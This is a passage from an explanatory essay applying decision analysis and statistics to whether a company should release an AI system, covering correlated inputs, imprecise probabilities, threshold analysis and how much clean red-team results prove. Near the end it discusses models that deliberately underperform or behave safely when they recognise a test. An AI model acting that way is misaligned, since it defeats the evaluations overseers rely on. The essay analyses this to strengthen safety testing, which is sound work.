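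| Average | 0.9% | 990 | −0.96 |

The average probability and average loss are the same as in the base case, but the average gap is −0.96 instead of +1.00. The base case multiplied the two averages. Because the heavier loss comes with the higher probability, the correct calculation multiplies p by L in each case and then averages the products.

The difference between the two calculations is the covariance of p and L, the average product of their deviations from their means. In each case, p and L are both above or both below their means, p by 0.4 percentage points and L by 490. The covariance is therefore 0.004 × 490 = 1.96, and the gap is 1.00 − 1.96 = −0.96. If the higher probability came with the smaller loss, the gap would be 1.00 + 1.96 = 2.96. With these spreads, withholding is better when the correlation between p and L is above 0.51.

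A more capable system's larger benefit does not make up for this. If the benefit is 5 in the first case and 15 in the second, the average benefit is still 10, and the average gap falls slightly, to −0.98. The benefit is multiplied by the probability that nothing goes wrong, which is close to 1 in both cases, so the average benefit matters much more than how it is split between them.

Analysts in health economics usually vary inputs independently and pay little or no attention to correlation, according to the University of York's *PSA Correlation*. *Evidence synthesis, parameter correlation and probabilistic sensitivity analysis* (Ades, Claxton and Sculpher, 2006) points out that evidence often creates correlations, because many studies measure a combination of several inputs. Suppose testers find that 12% of serious attempts at misuse get past the safeguards and obtain usable help. This supports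 the product of the second- and third-stage estimates, 30% × 40%, but not either estimate separately. If the chance of getting past the safeguards is really 40%, the chance of usable help must be about 30%. An analyst who varied the two independently would include pairs such as 40% and 50%, whose product of 20% contradicts the test.

Ades and colleagues conclude that analysts need probabilistic methods to estimate expected values as well as to test their sensitivity. The release decision supports this, since no one-way or two-way test around the base case would have shown that the +1.00 was wrong.

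### Drawing all the inputs at once

Doubilet, Begg and Weinstein (1985) proposed a method for varying every input together, because traditional sensitivity analysis becomes cumbersome with more than two. They called it probabilistic sensitivity analysis. It works as follows:

1. The analyst gives each uncertain probability and utility a distribution. In their version two numbers are enough to specify it, the baseline estimate and one end of a 95% confidence interval.
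2. A computer draws a value for every input from these distributions. Correlated inputs have to be drawn together.
3. With those values, it calculates the expected utility of each option.
4. It repeats the draw many times and records the results.

Doubilet and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation of each option's expected utility, how often each option is best, and how often it gains or loses more than a stated amount compared with the others.

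Each draw is a set of possible true values for the inputs, not a simulation of whether an incident happens. Briggs, Weinstein and colleagues, in *Model Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty*, call the chance that remains when all the inputs are known first-order uncertainty, and uncertainty about the inputs second-order uncertainty. The expected value within each draw already covers the first kind, and the repeated draws explore the second. They treat mistakes in the model's structure as a further kind. More draws don't correct a structural mistake, such as a stage missing from the chain.

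Now apply the method to the release decision, with only p uncertain. The company's best estimate is 0.9%, and the upper end of its 95% interval is 2.7%. A common choice for rare events is a lognormal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and has a long tail of high values. But the best estimate could be the mean of that distribution or its median, the value that p is equally likely to be above or below. With a single uncertain input, the results can be calculated exactly:

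| Result | 0.9% is the mean | 0.9% is the median |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | +1.00 | −0.53 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Release is better | 69% of draws | 57% of draws |
| Release is better by more than 5 | 30% of draws | 15% of draws |
| Release is worse by more than 10 | 6.5% of draws | 7.7% of draws |

If 0.9% is the median, release is better in most draws but has the lower expected value, so a company that maximizes expected value should withhold the system. Release can never gain more than 10, however safe the system is, but it loses more than 10 in almost 8% of draws, and these losses outweigh the more frequent gains. An expert who says "about 0.9%, but it could be as high as 2.7%" has therefore not given enough information to decide, because the expert hasn't said whether 0.9% is the median. Briggs and colleagues treat estimating an input and estimating its uncertainty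 as a single process, which would raise this question at the start.

The share of draws in which release is better is the probability, given the chosen distributions, that someone who knew the true inputs would prefer release. It differs from the probability that the release causes no incident, which is about 99% in both columns. The share is not enough to choose between the options, because it counts a draw in which release is better by 0.01 the same as one in which it is worse by 20.

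Frick and Shillcut (2008) found a similar discrepancy in an invented medical decision. A doctor can operate at once, or wait in case the condition resolves on its own and perform a more complex operation if it does not. At the paper's best estimates, the two options cost the same if 76% of cases resolve. When Frick and Shillcut fixed that rate at 76% and drew the other inputs 1,000 times, waiting was cheaper in 63% of the simulations. Waiting was never cheaper at a rate of 71% or below and always cheaper at 79% or above. They conclude that the certainty a decision maker needs depends on their aversion to risk. That is reasonable for costs in money, but the utilities in the release decision already reflect attitude to risk, so also requiring 90% of the draws to favor an option would count that attitude twice.

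The share of draws is more useful as a sign that further evidence might change the choice, but it doesn't measure how much worse a wrong choice would be. Briggs and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the expected value of perfect information beside it.

Near ties also need many draws. With a standard deviation of 6.4, a simulation of 100 draws estimates the mean gap to within about ±1.3 at 95% confidence, which is too coarse to tell −0.53 from +0.5. About 16,000 draws reduce the margin to ±0.1. The Bayesian method of Oakley and O'Hagan needs far fewer runs than ordinary simulation, which helps when each run of the model is slow. Critchfield and Willard-Gallo (1986) used simulation to identify which inputs matter most to a decision, using the example of whether to give a patient anticoagulants or only observe them.

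### When no single distribution seems justified

Probabilistic sensitivity analysis assumes the analyst can say how likely each value of an input is. Suppose the company's experts can say only that the probability of an incident is between 0.6% and 1.5%. The gap then ranges from +4 to −5.

A strict expected-value maximizer assigns weights to the values in this range, averages them and chooses the option that is better at that average. Weights of two thirds on 0.6% and one third on 1.5% give an average of 0.9%, which makes release better, while equal weights give 1.05%, which makes withholding better. If the evidence does not favour one set of weights over the other, the choice seems to depend on weights the company made up.

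Defenders of imprecise probabilities say that a decision maker should not make up a precise probability. They represent a belief by a set of probabilities instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee whose members each hold a different precise opinion. One option is clearly better than another only if every member ranks it higher. If the members disagree, the decision maker needs a further rule. For example, if release is the better option whenever the probability of harm is below 1%, and the whole range lies below 1%, then every member would favor release. So would every expected-value maximizer, whatever weights they gave to the probabilities in the range.

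The main argument for this view, which the philosopher James Joyce makes, is that the proper response to incomplete or ambiguous evidence is to refrain from assigning a precise probability. Even someone with unlimited computing power would have no reason, given the same evidence, to settle on 0.90% instead of 0.95%.

A second argument distinguishes indecision from indifference. A small improvement to either of two options settles the matter for someone who has judged them equally good, but not necessarily for someone who is undecided and has made no such judgement. If the company were certain that p was exactly 1%, adding 0.1 to the benefit would make release better. With a range of 0.6% to 1.5%, the same addition leaves the committee as divided as before. A single averaged number doesn't show whether the gap between the options is zero or its sign is unknown.

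There is also experimental evidence from a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies that it is less probable, so no single probability fits both. A set of probabilities fits both if people judge each bet by its worst case. Red wins a third of the time, but blue might never win. "Not red" wins two thirds of the time, but "not blue" might win only a third. According to the encyclopedia, some experiments find this pattern less often, and it may come from a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet has rigged it. The pattern is also only weak evidence of how people should choose, because it shows how they do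 choose.

#### Rules for choosing from a set

The rules differ most when there is a compromise option. Suppose vetted access is worth +0.8 without an incident, instead of the +1.5 used earlier, and is otherwise unchanged:

| Option | Expected value at p = 0.6% | At 0.9% | At 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +4.00 | +1.00 | −5.00 |
| Vetted access | +0.21 | −0.09 | −0.69 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

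Vetted access is never the best option, because full release is better than it at any probability below 1.02% and withholding is better than it at any probability above 0.81%. Neither alternative is better than vetted access over the whole range.

The philosopher Isaac Levi requires an option to be best under at least one admissible probability, a condition he calls E-admissibility (*Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, 1999). This would rule out vetted access here. The statistician Peter Walley uses a weaker condition, E-maximality, which allows vetted access because it requires only that no single rival be better under every admissible probability. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin select the option with the highest minimum expected value, which here is withholding, with a minimum of 0.

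Levi argues that Walley's rule discards information. He compares two choices, each offering two gambles on opposite outcomes and the option of doing nothing. In the first choice, each gamble wins $55 or loses $45, so at least one gamble has a positive expected value whatever the probabilities. In the second, each wins $45 or loses $55, and doing nothing is best if the outcomes are about equally likely. Walley's rule permits doing nothing in both choices because it compares options only in pairs, while Levi's rule permits it only in the second.

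Walley answers that the rules agree if the decision maker can also choose at random between options. In the release decision, a lottery with a 9% chance of full release and a 91% chance of withholding has a higher expected value than vetted access, whatever the probability of an incident. If that lottery were an option, his rule would exclude vetted access too. Levi replies that such lotteries are rarely available. A company could hold one, but it might have difficulty explaining the result to a regulator.

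Levi's own rule still leaves two options, full release and withholding. He then allows a secondary criterion, such as choosing the remaining option with the highest minimum expected value, which here is withholding. He does not regard this as pessimism about the probability, because the person deciding has already used everything they believe about it. But he does not require this criterion, so a company that prefers another may choose full release.

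#### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga objects in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that no rule of this kind is acceptable. He imagines a person who is offered two bets, one after the other, on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. The person knows in advance that both bets are coming, cares only about money and learns nothing between them. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is certainly a mistake.

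Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. Every precise probability meets at least one of these conditions, so nobody with a precise probability makes the mistake of refusing both bets. But if someone's probability is the whole interval from 10% to 80%, each bet is good at some values in that interval and bad at others. Permissive rules, including Levi's and Walley's, therefore allow that person to refuse both in turn.

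Elga considers several repairs. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the interval, 45%. But if the evidence is too vague to support a precise probability, it is hard to see how it could support precise betting odds. Refusing Bet A could instead narrow the interval to between 60% and 80%, which would make Bet B attractive. By the same reasoning, though, someone who puts on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence about the weather. Or the person could be bound by a plan to take Bet B after refusing Bet A. But when the person chooses, Bet B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered Bet A, and the person cares only about consequences.

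Levi had already answered a similar worry raised by Walley. He argued that someone who expects both bets should treat them as one decision and take both, while someone who does not expect the second has no reason to regret refusing the first. This answer works if the person can commit to taking both bets, but Elga's case is harder because the person can still refuse the second bet when it is offered. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

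Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdraws part of the argument and accepts that it does not rule out the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value. A person who follows this rule foresees that after taking Bet A they would also take Bet B, to guarantee the $5, and that after refusing Bet A they would refuse Bet B and end with nothing. So they take Bet A. But the rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information, which is a serious defect for a company that could run another safety test before release.

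Elga argues that a rational person must have a precise probability, but he leaves open that the same evidence may permit different precise probabilities. Even if he is right, two safety officers with identical evidence could hold probabilities of 0.9% and 1.1%, both meet his standard, and recommend opposite decisions in a near tie.

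## Checking whether the evidence rules out a reversal

In the base case, release stops being the better option once the probability of an incident exceeds 1.0%. How much this matters depends on whether the company's evidence is consistent with a probability that high. Medical guideline writers face the same question when they recommend a treatment based on imperfect trials, and statisticians at the University of Bristol have developed a procedure for answering it.

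### Decision-invariant intervals

Guideline writers often have to choose among many treatments when no single trial compares them all. They use network meta-analysis, which combines trials that each compare a few of them. If some trials compare A with B and others compare B with C, the analysis can estimate the difference between A and C.

In *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence*, Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2019) calculate how far each estimate in such an analysis could move before the recommendation changed, and which treatment would then be recommended instead. The range over which the recommendation stays the same is the estimate's decision-invariant interval. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2018) give the formula in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta-analysis*. The analyst divides the best treatment's lead over each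 rival by the estimate's influence on that lead, which gives the change in the estimate that would erase the lead. The smallest such change in each direction marks an end of the interval. The bounds in influence diagrams came from the same calculation.

The next step is to compare the invariant interval with the estimate's 95% confidence interval, which reflects sampling error, the chance variation that comes from which patients were in the trial. Sampling error in that estimate is unlikely to change the recommendation if the confidence interval lies inside the invariant interval, but it could if the confidence interval extends beyond it.

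A confidence interval doesn't cover bias, such as the exaggerated benefit that can appear when patients know which treatment they are getting. Enrolling more patients narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the bias. Phillippo and colleagues therefore ask for a separate judgement of whether a bias of the size and direction needed to reverse the decision is plausible. The invariant interval gives that size and direction. People who know the field have to make the judgement, with help from research on how much particular flaws distort trial results.

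One of their examples is a British guideline on preventing migraine, with 11 studies of eight options, including a placebo. The rule was to recommend any treatment that prevented at least 0.5 headache days a month compared with placebo and came within 0.5 days of the most effective treatment. Three drugs qualified:

| Drug | Change in headache days per month | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
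| Propranolol | −1.19 | −2.20 to −0.20 |
| Amitriptyline | −1.14 | −2.45 to 0.16 |
| Topiramate | −1.04 | −1.52 to −0.58 |

(A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.)

A fourth regimen, listed as propranolol/nadolol, narrowly missed being recommended. It would be recommended if the evidence comparing it with placebo shifted in its favour by 0.09 days a month, or about two hours. The credible interval extends further than that, so sampling error could change the recommendation. Bias in this comparison probably couldn't change it, because bias usually makes a drug look better against placebo than it is, and correcting for that would move the regimen further from being recommended.

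The direction has to be checked for every comparison, though. The supplementary tables of Phillippo and colleagues show that the fourth regimen would also join the list if the trials had overstated topiramate's advantage over placebo by 0.14 days, and bias is likely in that direction. Neither change would do patients much harm, since it would only add a treatment almost as good as the others. A drug would leave the list only if the evidence on some comparison moved by at least 0.40 days.

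Weak evidence is not necessarily a problem for the recommendation. In a comparison of clot-dissolving drugs, Phillippo and colleagues found that the best treatment would change if one trial's estimated log odds ratio, which had a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.13, changed by 0.01. They also found that the estimates from several much less precise trials could change by any believable amount without changing the best treatment. They suggest that guideline writers would probably recommend any of the three leading drugs if cost and side effects did not separate them.

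In *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016) had already compared this approach with GRADE, a system that rates evidence from very low to high quality. They found that the recommendation was sensitive to plausible bias in 3 of 10 estimates for weight-loss programmes and 6 of 16 for osteoporosis drugs. These estimates were no more likely than the others to have a low GRADE rating. The counts depend on how much bias is considered plausible. For osteoporosis, Caldwell and colleagues allowed a bias of 0.5 in the log odds ratio, which they consider generous. At 0.4, bias in only three of the estimates could change the recommendation.

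Researchers still use the method. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* examined accident prevention for young children and found that the recommendation on preventing falls was robust but the one on preventing poisoning was not.

### The same check on a release decision

Invariant intervals are also useful for the individual estimates in a chain, like the five behind the 0.9%. The third estimate was a 40% chance that the system gives usable help. If the other four estimates stay fixed, release remains the better choice until this chance reaches 44.4%.

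Suppose the 40% came from 300 attempts by testers, of which 120 succeeded. The 95% confidence interval runs from 34.5% to 45.5%, which extends past the limit, so sampling error in this one estimate could reverse the choice. With 500 attempts and the same success rate, the upper bound would be 44.3%, just inside the limit.

The extra 200 attempts don't help if the testers are less skilled than the people who would misuse the system. The company would have to judge whether real attackers might succeed at least 11% more often than its testers, which would be hard to rule out. The other four stages need the same two checks, and even if each stage passes both, there could still be small errors in all five at once.

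### What a clean test result rules out

Tests for rare harm often find none at all. If a company runs n independent trials and observes no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials this gives 0.99%. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three.

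We assume for now that each trial fairly represents the whole release, so the harm rate in testing is the probability p in the release decision. If 300 trials produce no harm, the upper bound on p is just below the break-even value of 1%. A single harmful result raises the bound to about 1.6%.

| Harmful results in 300 trials | 95% upper bound | Expected harm rate | Trials needed for a bound below 1% |
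|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.33% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.66% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.99% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.32% | 773 |

The third column assumes that every harm rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the test. The expected harm rate is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of harmful results. Since the value gap is linear in p, this expected rate determines which option has the higher expected value. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, one harmful result stops the test from ruling out a reversal, but withholding does not become the better option until the third. Failing to rule out a reversal may be a reason to test further, depending on the cost of testing, but it is not a reason to reverse the decision.

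The usual formula for a confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, fails badly here. It gives an upper bound of zero when there are no harmful results. For one harmful result in 300, it gives 0.88%, when the correct bound is above 1%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems (2026)* cites a 2025 study by Bowyer and colleagues which found that these intervals are unreliable for evaluations with a few hundred items or fewer.

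Many systems that the company should release would also be unlikely to complete 300 trials without causing harm. A system with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half the break-even value, would do so only 22% of the time. At the base-case rate of 0.9%, the chance is 6.6%.

A larger test can include some harmful results and still rule out a reversal, but the number of trials needed rises steeply as the observed rate approaches the break-even value. *CORE-RL (2026)*, which tests control policies trained by trial and error in simulated environments, shows this pattern. About 45 trials without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but the number grows rapidly when the observed failure rate is close to 5%. In the release decision, if exactly 0.9% of trials resulted in harm, the company would need about 27,000 trials to bring the 95% upper bound below 1%. Even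 with that many trials, a system whose true rate is 0.9% would pass only about half the time.

### How strong a clean result has to be

The 95% level is a convention that takes no account of what a mistake would cost. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, derives the required strength of evidence from the costs instead. (A red team attacks a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

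Kaur compares two hypotheses about a system. If it is unsafe, its harm rate is p_u, and if it is acceptably safe, its rate is p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and smaller ratios are stronger evidence of safety. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 300 clean trials give a ratio of 0.22, which divides the odds that the system is unsafe by about 4.5. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 clean trials give a ratio of only 0.77. Clean trials are weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because a clean result was likely anyway.

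One harmful result in 300 trials gives a ratio of 0.44 for the first pair of rates. This still favours the safe hypothesis, but half as strongly as a clean result does. The rise in the upper bound from 0.99% to 1.6% can give the false impression that the evidence now favours the other hypothesis.

The likelihood ratio needed for release follows from the loss ratio, here written L. By the 1975 treatment threshold, releasing is better when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/L. After the test, those odds are the prior odds O₀ multiplied by Λ, so a clean result justifies release if

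Λ ≤ 1/(L × O₀)

At a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the clean result must have a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. The table gives the number of clean trials needed to reach the required likelihood ratio when the safe rate is half the unsafe rate. The figures for a loss ratio of 100 are Kaur's, and the other two columns are calculated with the same formula.

| Harm rate if unsafe | Loss ratio 100 | Loss ratio 200 | Loss ratio 1,000 |
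|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 1,052 | 1,372 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 10,589 | 13,806 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 105,959 | 138,145 |

In the first row, doubling the loss ratio adds only about 138 trials, because each clean trial multiplies the odds by about 0.995 and 138 clean trials halve them. A harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many trials. An error in the assumed harm rate therefore matters much more than the same proportional error in the loss ratio. This helps a company that can't say whether an incident would be 100 or 200 times as bad as a delay, but it also means that testing is least able to settle the question for the rarest harms.

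The prior odds have the same weak effect as the loss ratio. In the earlier Bayesian-network example, with a 5% prior probability and a loss ratio of 99, the likelihood ratio can be no higher than 19/99, or 0.192. Passing the test in that example had a likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.87, or 0.172, which is just under the limit. With harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, 328 clean trials would meet the same limit.

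#### Two fixed rates

The number of clean trials needed depends heavily on which two harm rates the analyst compares. If a safe system never causes harm and an unsafe one causes it in 1% of trials, 459 clean trials are enough at a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds. If the safe system's rate is 0.9%, which is more relevant to a near tie, it takes 4,562. In practice, the true rate could fall anywhere in a range, so a more general method starts with a probability distribution over that range and updates it with the test results.

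A test that allows no harmful results is also hard for a safe system to pass. A clean result over 915 trials would be convincing, but a system with the acceptable harm rate of 0.5% has only a 1% chance of producing one. Allowing some harmful results makes the test usable. With 3,000 trials and at most 15 harmful results, the likelihood ratio is still below 0.01, and the same system has a 57% chance of passing.

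#### Harms too rare for ordinary tests

Kaur assumes that no one could reasonably run more than 100,000 independent trials. At a loss ratio of 100 and even odds, a clean result from that many trials cannot justify release if the unsafe harm rate is below about 1 in 11,000. For such harms, Kaur recommends relying on evidence other than benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts) instead of making them larger.

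Making each trial more informative can strengthen the evidence. Suppose a team of expert attackers would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and three independent failures have a combined ratio of 0.0014. If the same team would break a safe system 85% of the time, even five failures have a combined ratio of only 0.13. Judging a red team's evidence therefore requires its success rate against safe systems as well as unsafe ones. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and measuring the actual rates would be difficult because the team would have to attack reference systems already known to be safe or unsafe. A hundred attempts in one campaign count as one trial because each attempt builds on the last.

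Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this altered version and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

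Their comparison of single and repeated requests shows why such methods are needed. Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. When asked each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Figures this sensitive to rare answers also depend on the automated judge that labels the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

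*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not alter the model, but repeatedly moves sampling effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare event. Both methods can find rates that ordinary sampling would miss, so Kaur's sample sizes are not a limit on all testing. But neither can find a harmful answer to a request that nobody thought to test.

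### Trials that are not independent

Nobody appears to have published a reply to Kaur's preprint, but other work from 2025 and 2026 is relevant to its assumptions, including the assumption that test results are independent. Test designers often produce many variants of one template. If the system handles one variant safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so the later variants add little information.

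Survey statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if prompts from the same template are no more alike in their results than prompts from different templates, and 1 if they always give the same result. For clusters of m prompts, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives a rough count of independent ones. With ten prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, 300 prompts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones.

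Kaur warns against putting this smaller number into the formula for the upper bound, and instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies from template to template. For 30 templates with ten prompts each and a correlation of 0.1, that model gives an upper bound of 1.4% after a clean result, instead of 0.99%. The company would need 430 clean prompts from 43 templates to get below 1%.

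The correlation can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ (2026)*, a benchmark on industrial maintenance, groups about 45 questions around each rule. Across 30 models, the average correlation within a rule was 0.896, which gave a design effect of about 40 and left the equivalent of about 130 independent questions. Safety prompts may well be less alike, but if their correlation were 0.9, the upper bound after 300 clean prompts from 30 templates would be about 7.5%.

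Correlation between test questions causes the most trouble in close comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation (2026)* estimates how many questions are needed to tell neighbouring models in a ranking apart. For the fourth and fifth models, the estimate was 432 when questions were treated as independent and 13,621 after a correction for clustering. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks (2025)* also found dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks. A company cannot always measure the correlation from its own test. Some benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* points out that so few clusters give the standard corrections little data to work from.

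Readers also need to know what counts as a trial. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%, so if the break-even value were 1%, this result would not settle the decision. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

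### From test prompts to real use

A clean test result bounds the harm rate only for prompts like the ones tested. Without an assumption about how those prompts relate to real use, it doesn't bound the harm rate after release, because all the harm could come from kinds of requests the test left out.

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is weaker evidence against the tests than it may appear, because the real queries came mostly from ordinary users and tests for misuse are supposed to resemble attacks. There seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to compare the tests with, and Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

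The wording of requests is a more direct problem. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without hostile intent, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The release decision would reverse if real use were only 11% more harmful than testing. Guideline writers have to judge this bias separately, and more trials with the same prompts do not reduce it. Angell and colleagues also report that estimates for many individual requests can predict average and worst-case harm on new ones, which helps if the new requests come from a similar source.

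The definition of harm can also change the rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (2026)* tested each model on the same 90 prompts, with 9,000 answers per model. The differences between the models' failure rates depended on whether every answer that was not a refusal counted as a failure. A company needs a definition that matches the incident to which it assigned a loss of 990.

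#### Many uses after one test

So far, each trial has stood for an entire release, but most tests measure something much smaller, such as the answer to one prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors (2025)* notes that a released model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than it did in testing, so it can fail in use even if the test prompts were perfectly representative. It proposes measuring how a risk score grows with the number of test queries and extrapolating to the scale of deployment.

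Suppose the system will answer a million risky queries, and one harmful answer is enough to cause an incident. To keep the probability of an incident below 1%, the harm rate per query must be below about 1 in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million independent test queries with no harmful answers. In practice, most harmful answers cause no serious incident, so the company also needs to estimate the probabilities of the steps that lead from a harmful answer to an incident.

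For tasks with several steps, the number of attempts matters in a less obvious way. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, which must complete four dangerous steps in order. Evaluators test each step ten times from a prepared starting point, and the agent fails every time. The problem is to find how many attempts the agent could make after release before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

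How much the 40 failed tests cover depends greatly on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the tests are enough to cover at least 169 attempts at single steps, with 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress, they cover only 10.

Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success at a step is never higher after release than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the test does not check this assumption. An agent that learned from its failures or got help from a user could violate it.

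### A system that behaves differently when tested

Researchers have shown that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. If an unsafe system recognizes some trials as tests and behaves safely in them, it causes harm less often in testing than in use, so finding no harm in testing is weaker evidence that the system is safe.

In Kaur's first case, the unsafe harm rate is 1%, the safe rate is 0.5%, the loss ratio is 100 and the odds are even. If an unsafe system recognizes a quarter of the trials, its harm rate in testing falls to 0.75%, and the number of clean trials needed doubles from 915 to 1,831. If it recognizes half of them, its rate in testing is 0.5%, the same as a safe system's, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of clean trials is evidence of safety.

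The calculation is simpler, and more worrying, if the system recognizes the evaluation as a whole. Let q be the probability that an unsafe system would recognize the evaluation and behave safely throughout. A clean result has a probability of at least q if the system is unsafe and at most 1 if it is safe, so the likelihood ratio cannot fall below q. To meet a standard of 0.01, the company would have to be at least 99% confident that an unsafe system would not recognize the test and behave safely throughout. Kaur uses information theory to make a related argument that if all the results depend on a single decision by the model about how to behave, combining more of them cannot provide more information than that decision carries.

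## What a wrong choice costs and whether to test further

A company whose evidence can't rule out a reversal in the ranking of its options can gather more evidence or choose based on what it has. The argument for choosing now is that when two options have almost the same expected value, picking the worse one loses almost nothing.

Kassirer and Pauker made this argument to doctors in "The Toss-up", a short 1981 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When an analysis gives two treatments nearly equal expected value, the doctor's choice between them makes little difference. In the release decision, at an estimated risk of 0.9%, withholding the system has an expected value 1.00 lower than releasing it, a tenth of the value of a safe release. But the argument assumes that the utilities cover everything that matters to the patient and that the doctor has no practical way to learn more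 first.

### Flat maxima

Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, give a mathematical reason why poor choices often reduce expected earnings only slightly. They were writing for psychologists who pay people for accurate judgements to encourage careful answers. In one example, a person says which of two objects is brighter, and earns a cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The best rule is to name the first object whenever the probability that it is brighter exceeds 50%. Any other cutoff between 25% and 75% would lose no more than about 8% of the best rule's expected earnings, if all probabilities came up equally often. Picking a new cutoff at random each time would lose at most 12%.

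A wrong cutoff changes the choice only when the probability lies between the wrong cutoff and the right one. If the cutoffs are close, the two options are worth nearly the same in all those cases. The loss therefore grows with the square of the error, and a graph of expected value against the cutoff is almost level near its peak. Decision theorists call this a flat maximum. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards remark that people had already rediscovered it, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times.

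The same thing happens when a company assesses many systems, with incident probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 5%, and releases every system below some cutoff. The right cutoff is 1%. If the company uses 1.1%, it loses 1% of the gain that the right cutoff would give over withholding everything. At 1.5% it loses 25%. At 2% it loses the whole gain, because the net harm from systems between 1% and 2% cancels the net benefit from those below 1%.

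Small errors in the cutoff also lose little expected value here, but for rare harms the error must be small relative to the cutoff. Moving the cutoff from 1% to 2% looks negligible on the 0 to 100% scale used in the brightness example, but it doubles the cutoff.

Expressing losses as percentages also requires a meaningful zero, which earnings in cents have and utilities do not. Adding 1,000 to every utility in the release decision would make a loss of 1.00 look like 0.1% of the total. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards conclude that getting probabilities and payoffs exactly right is unimportant, but they see a possible exception when stakes are large, since 1% of a billion-dollar decision is ten million dollars.

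The more serious limitation is that a flat maximum only compares choices made on the same evidence. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards hold the person's probability fixed and ask how much expected value a poor cutoff would lose. This doesn't measure the gain from a better-informed probability, which can be large in a near tie.

### Two beliefs with the same average

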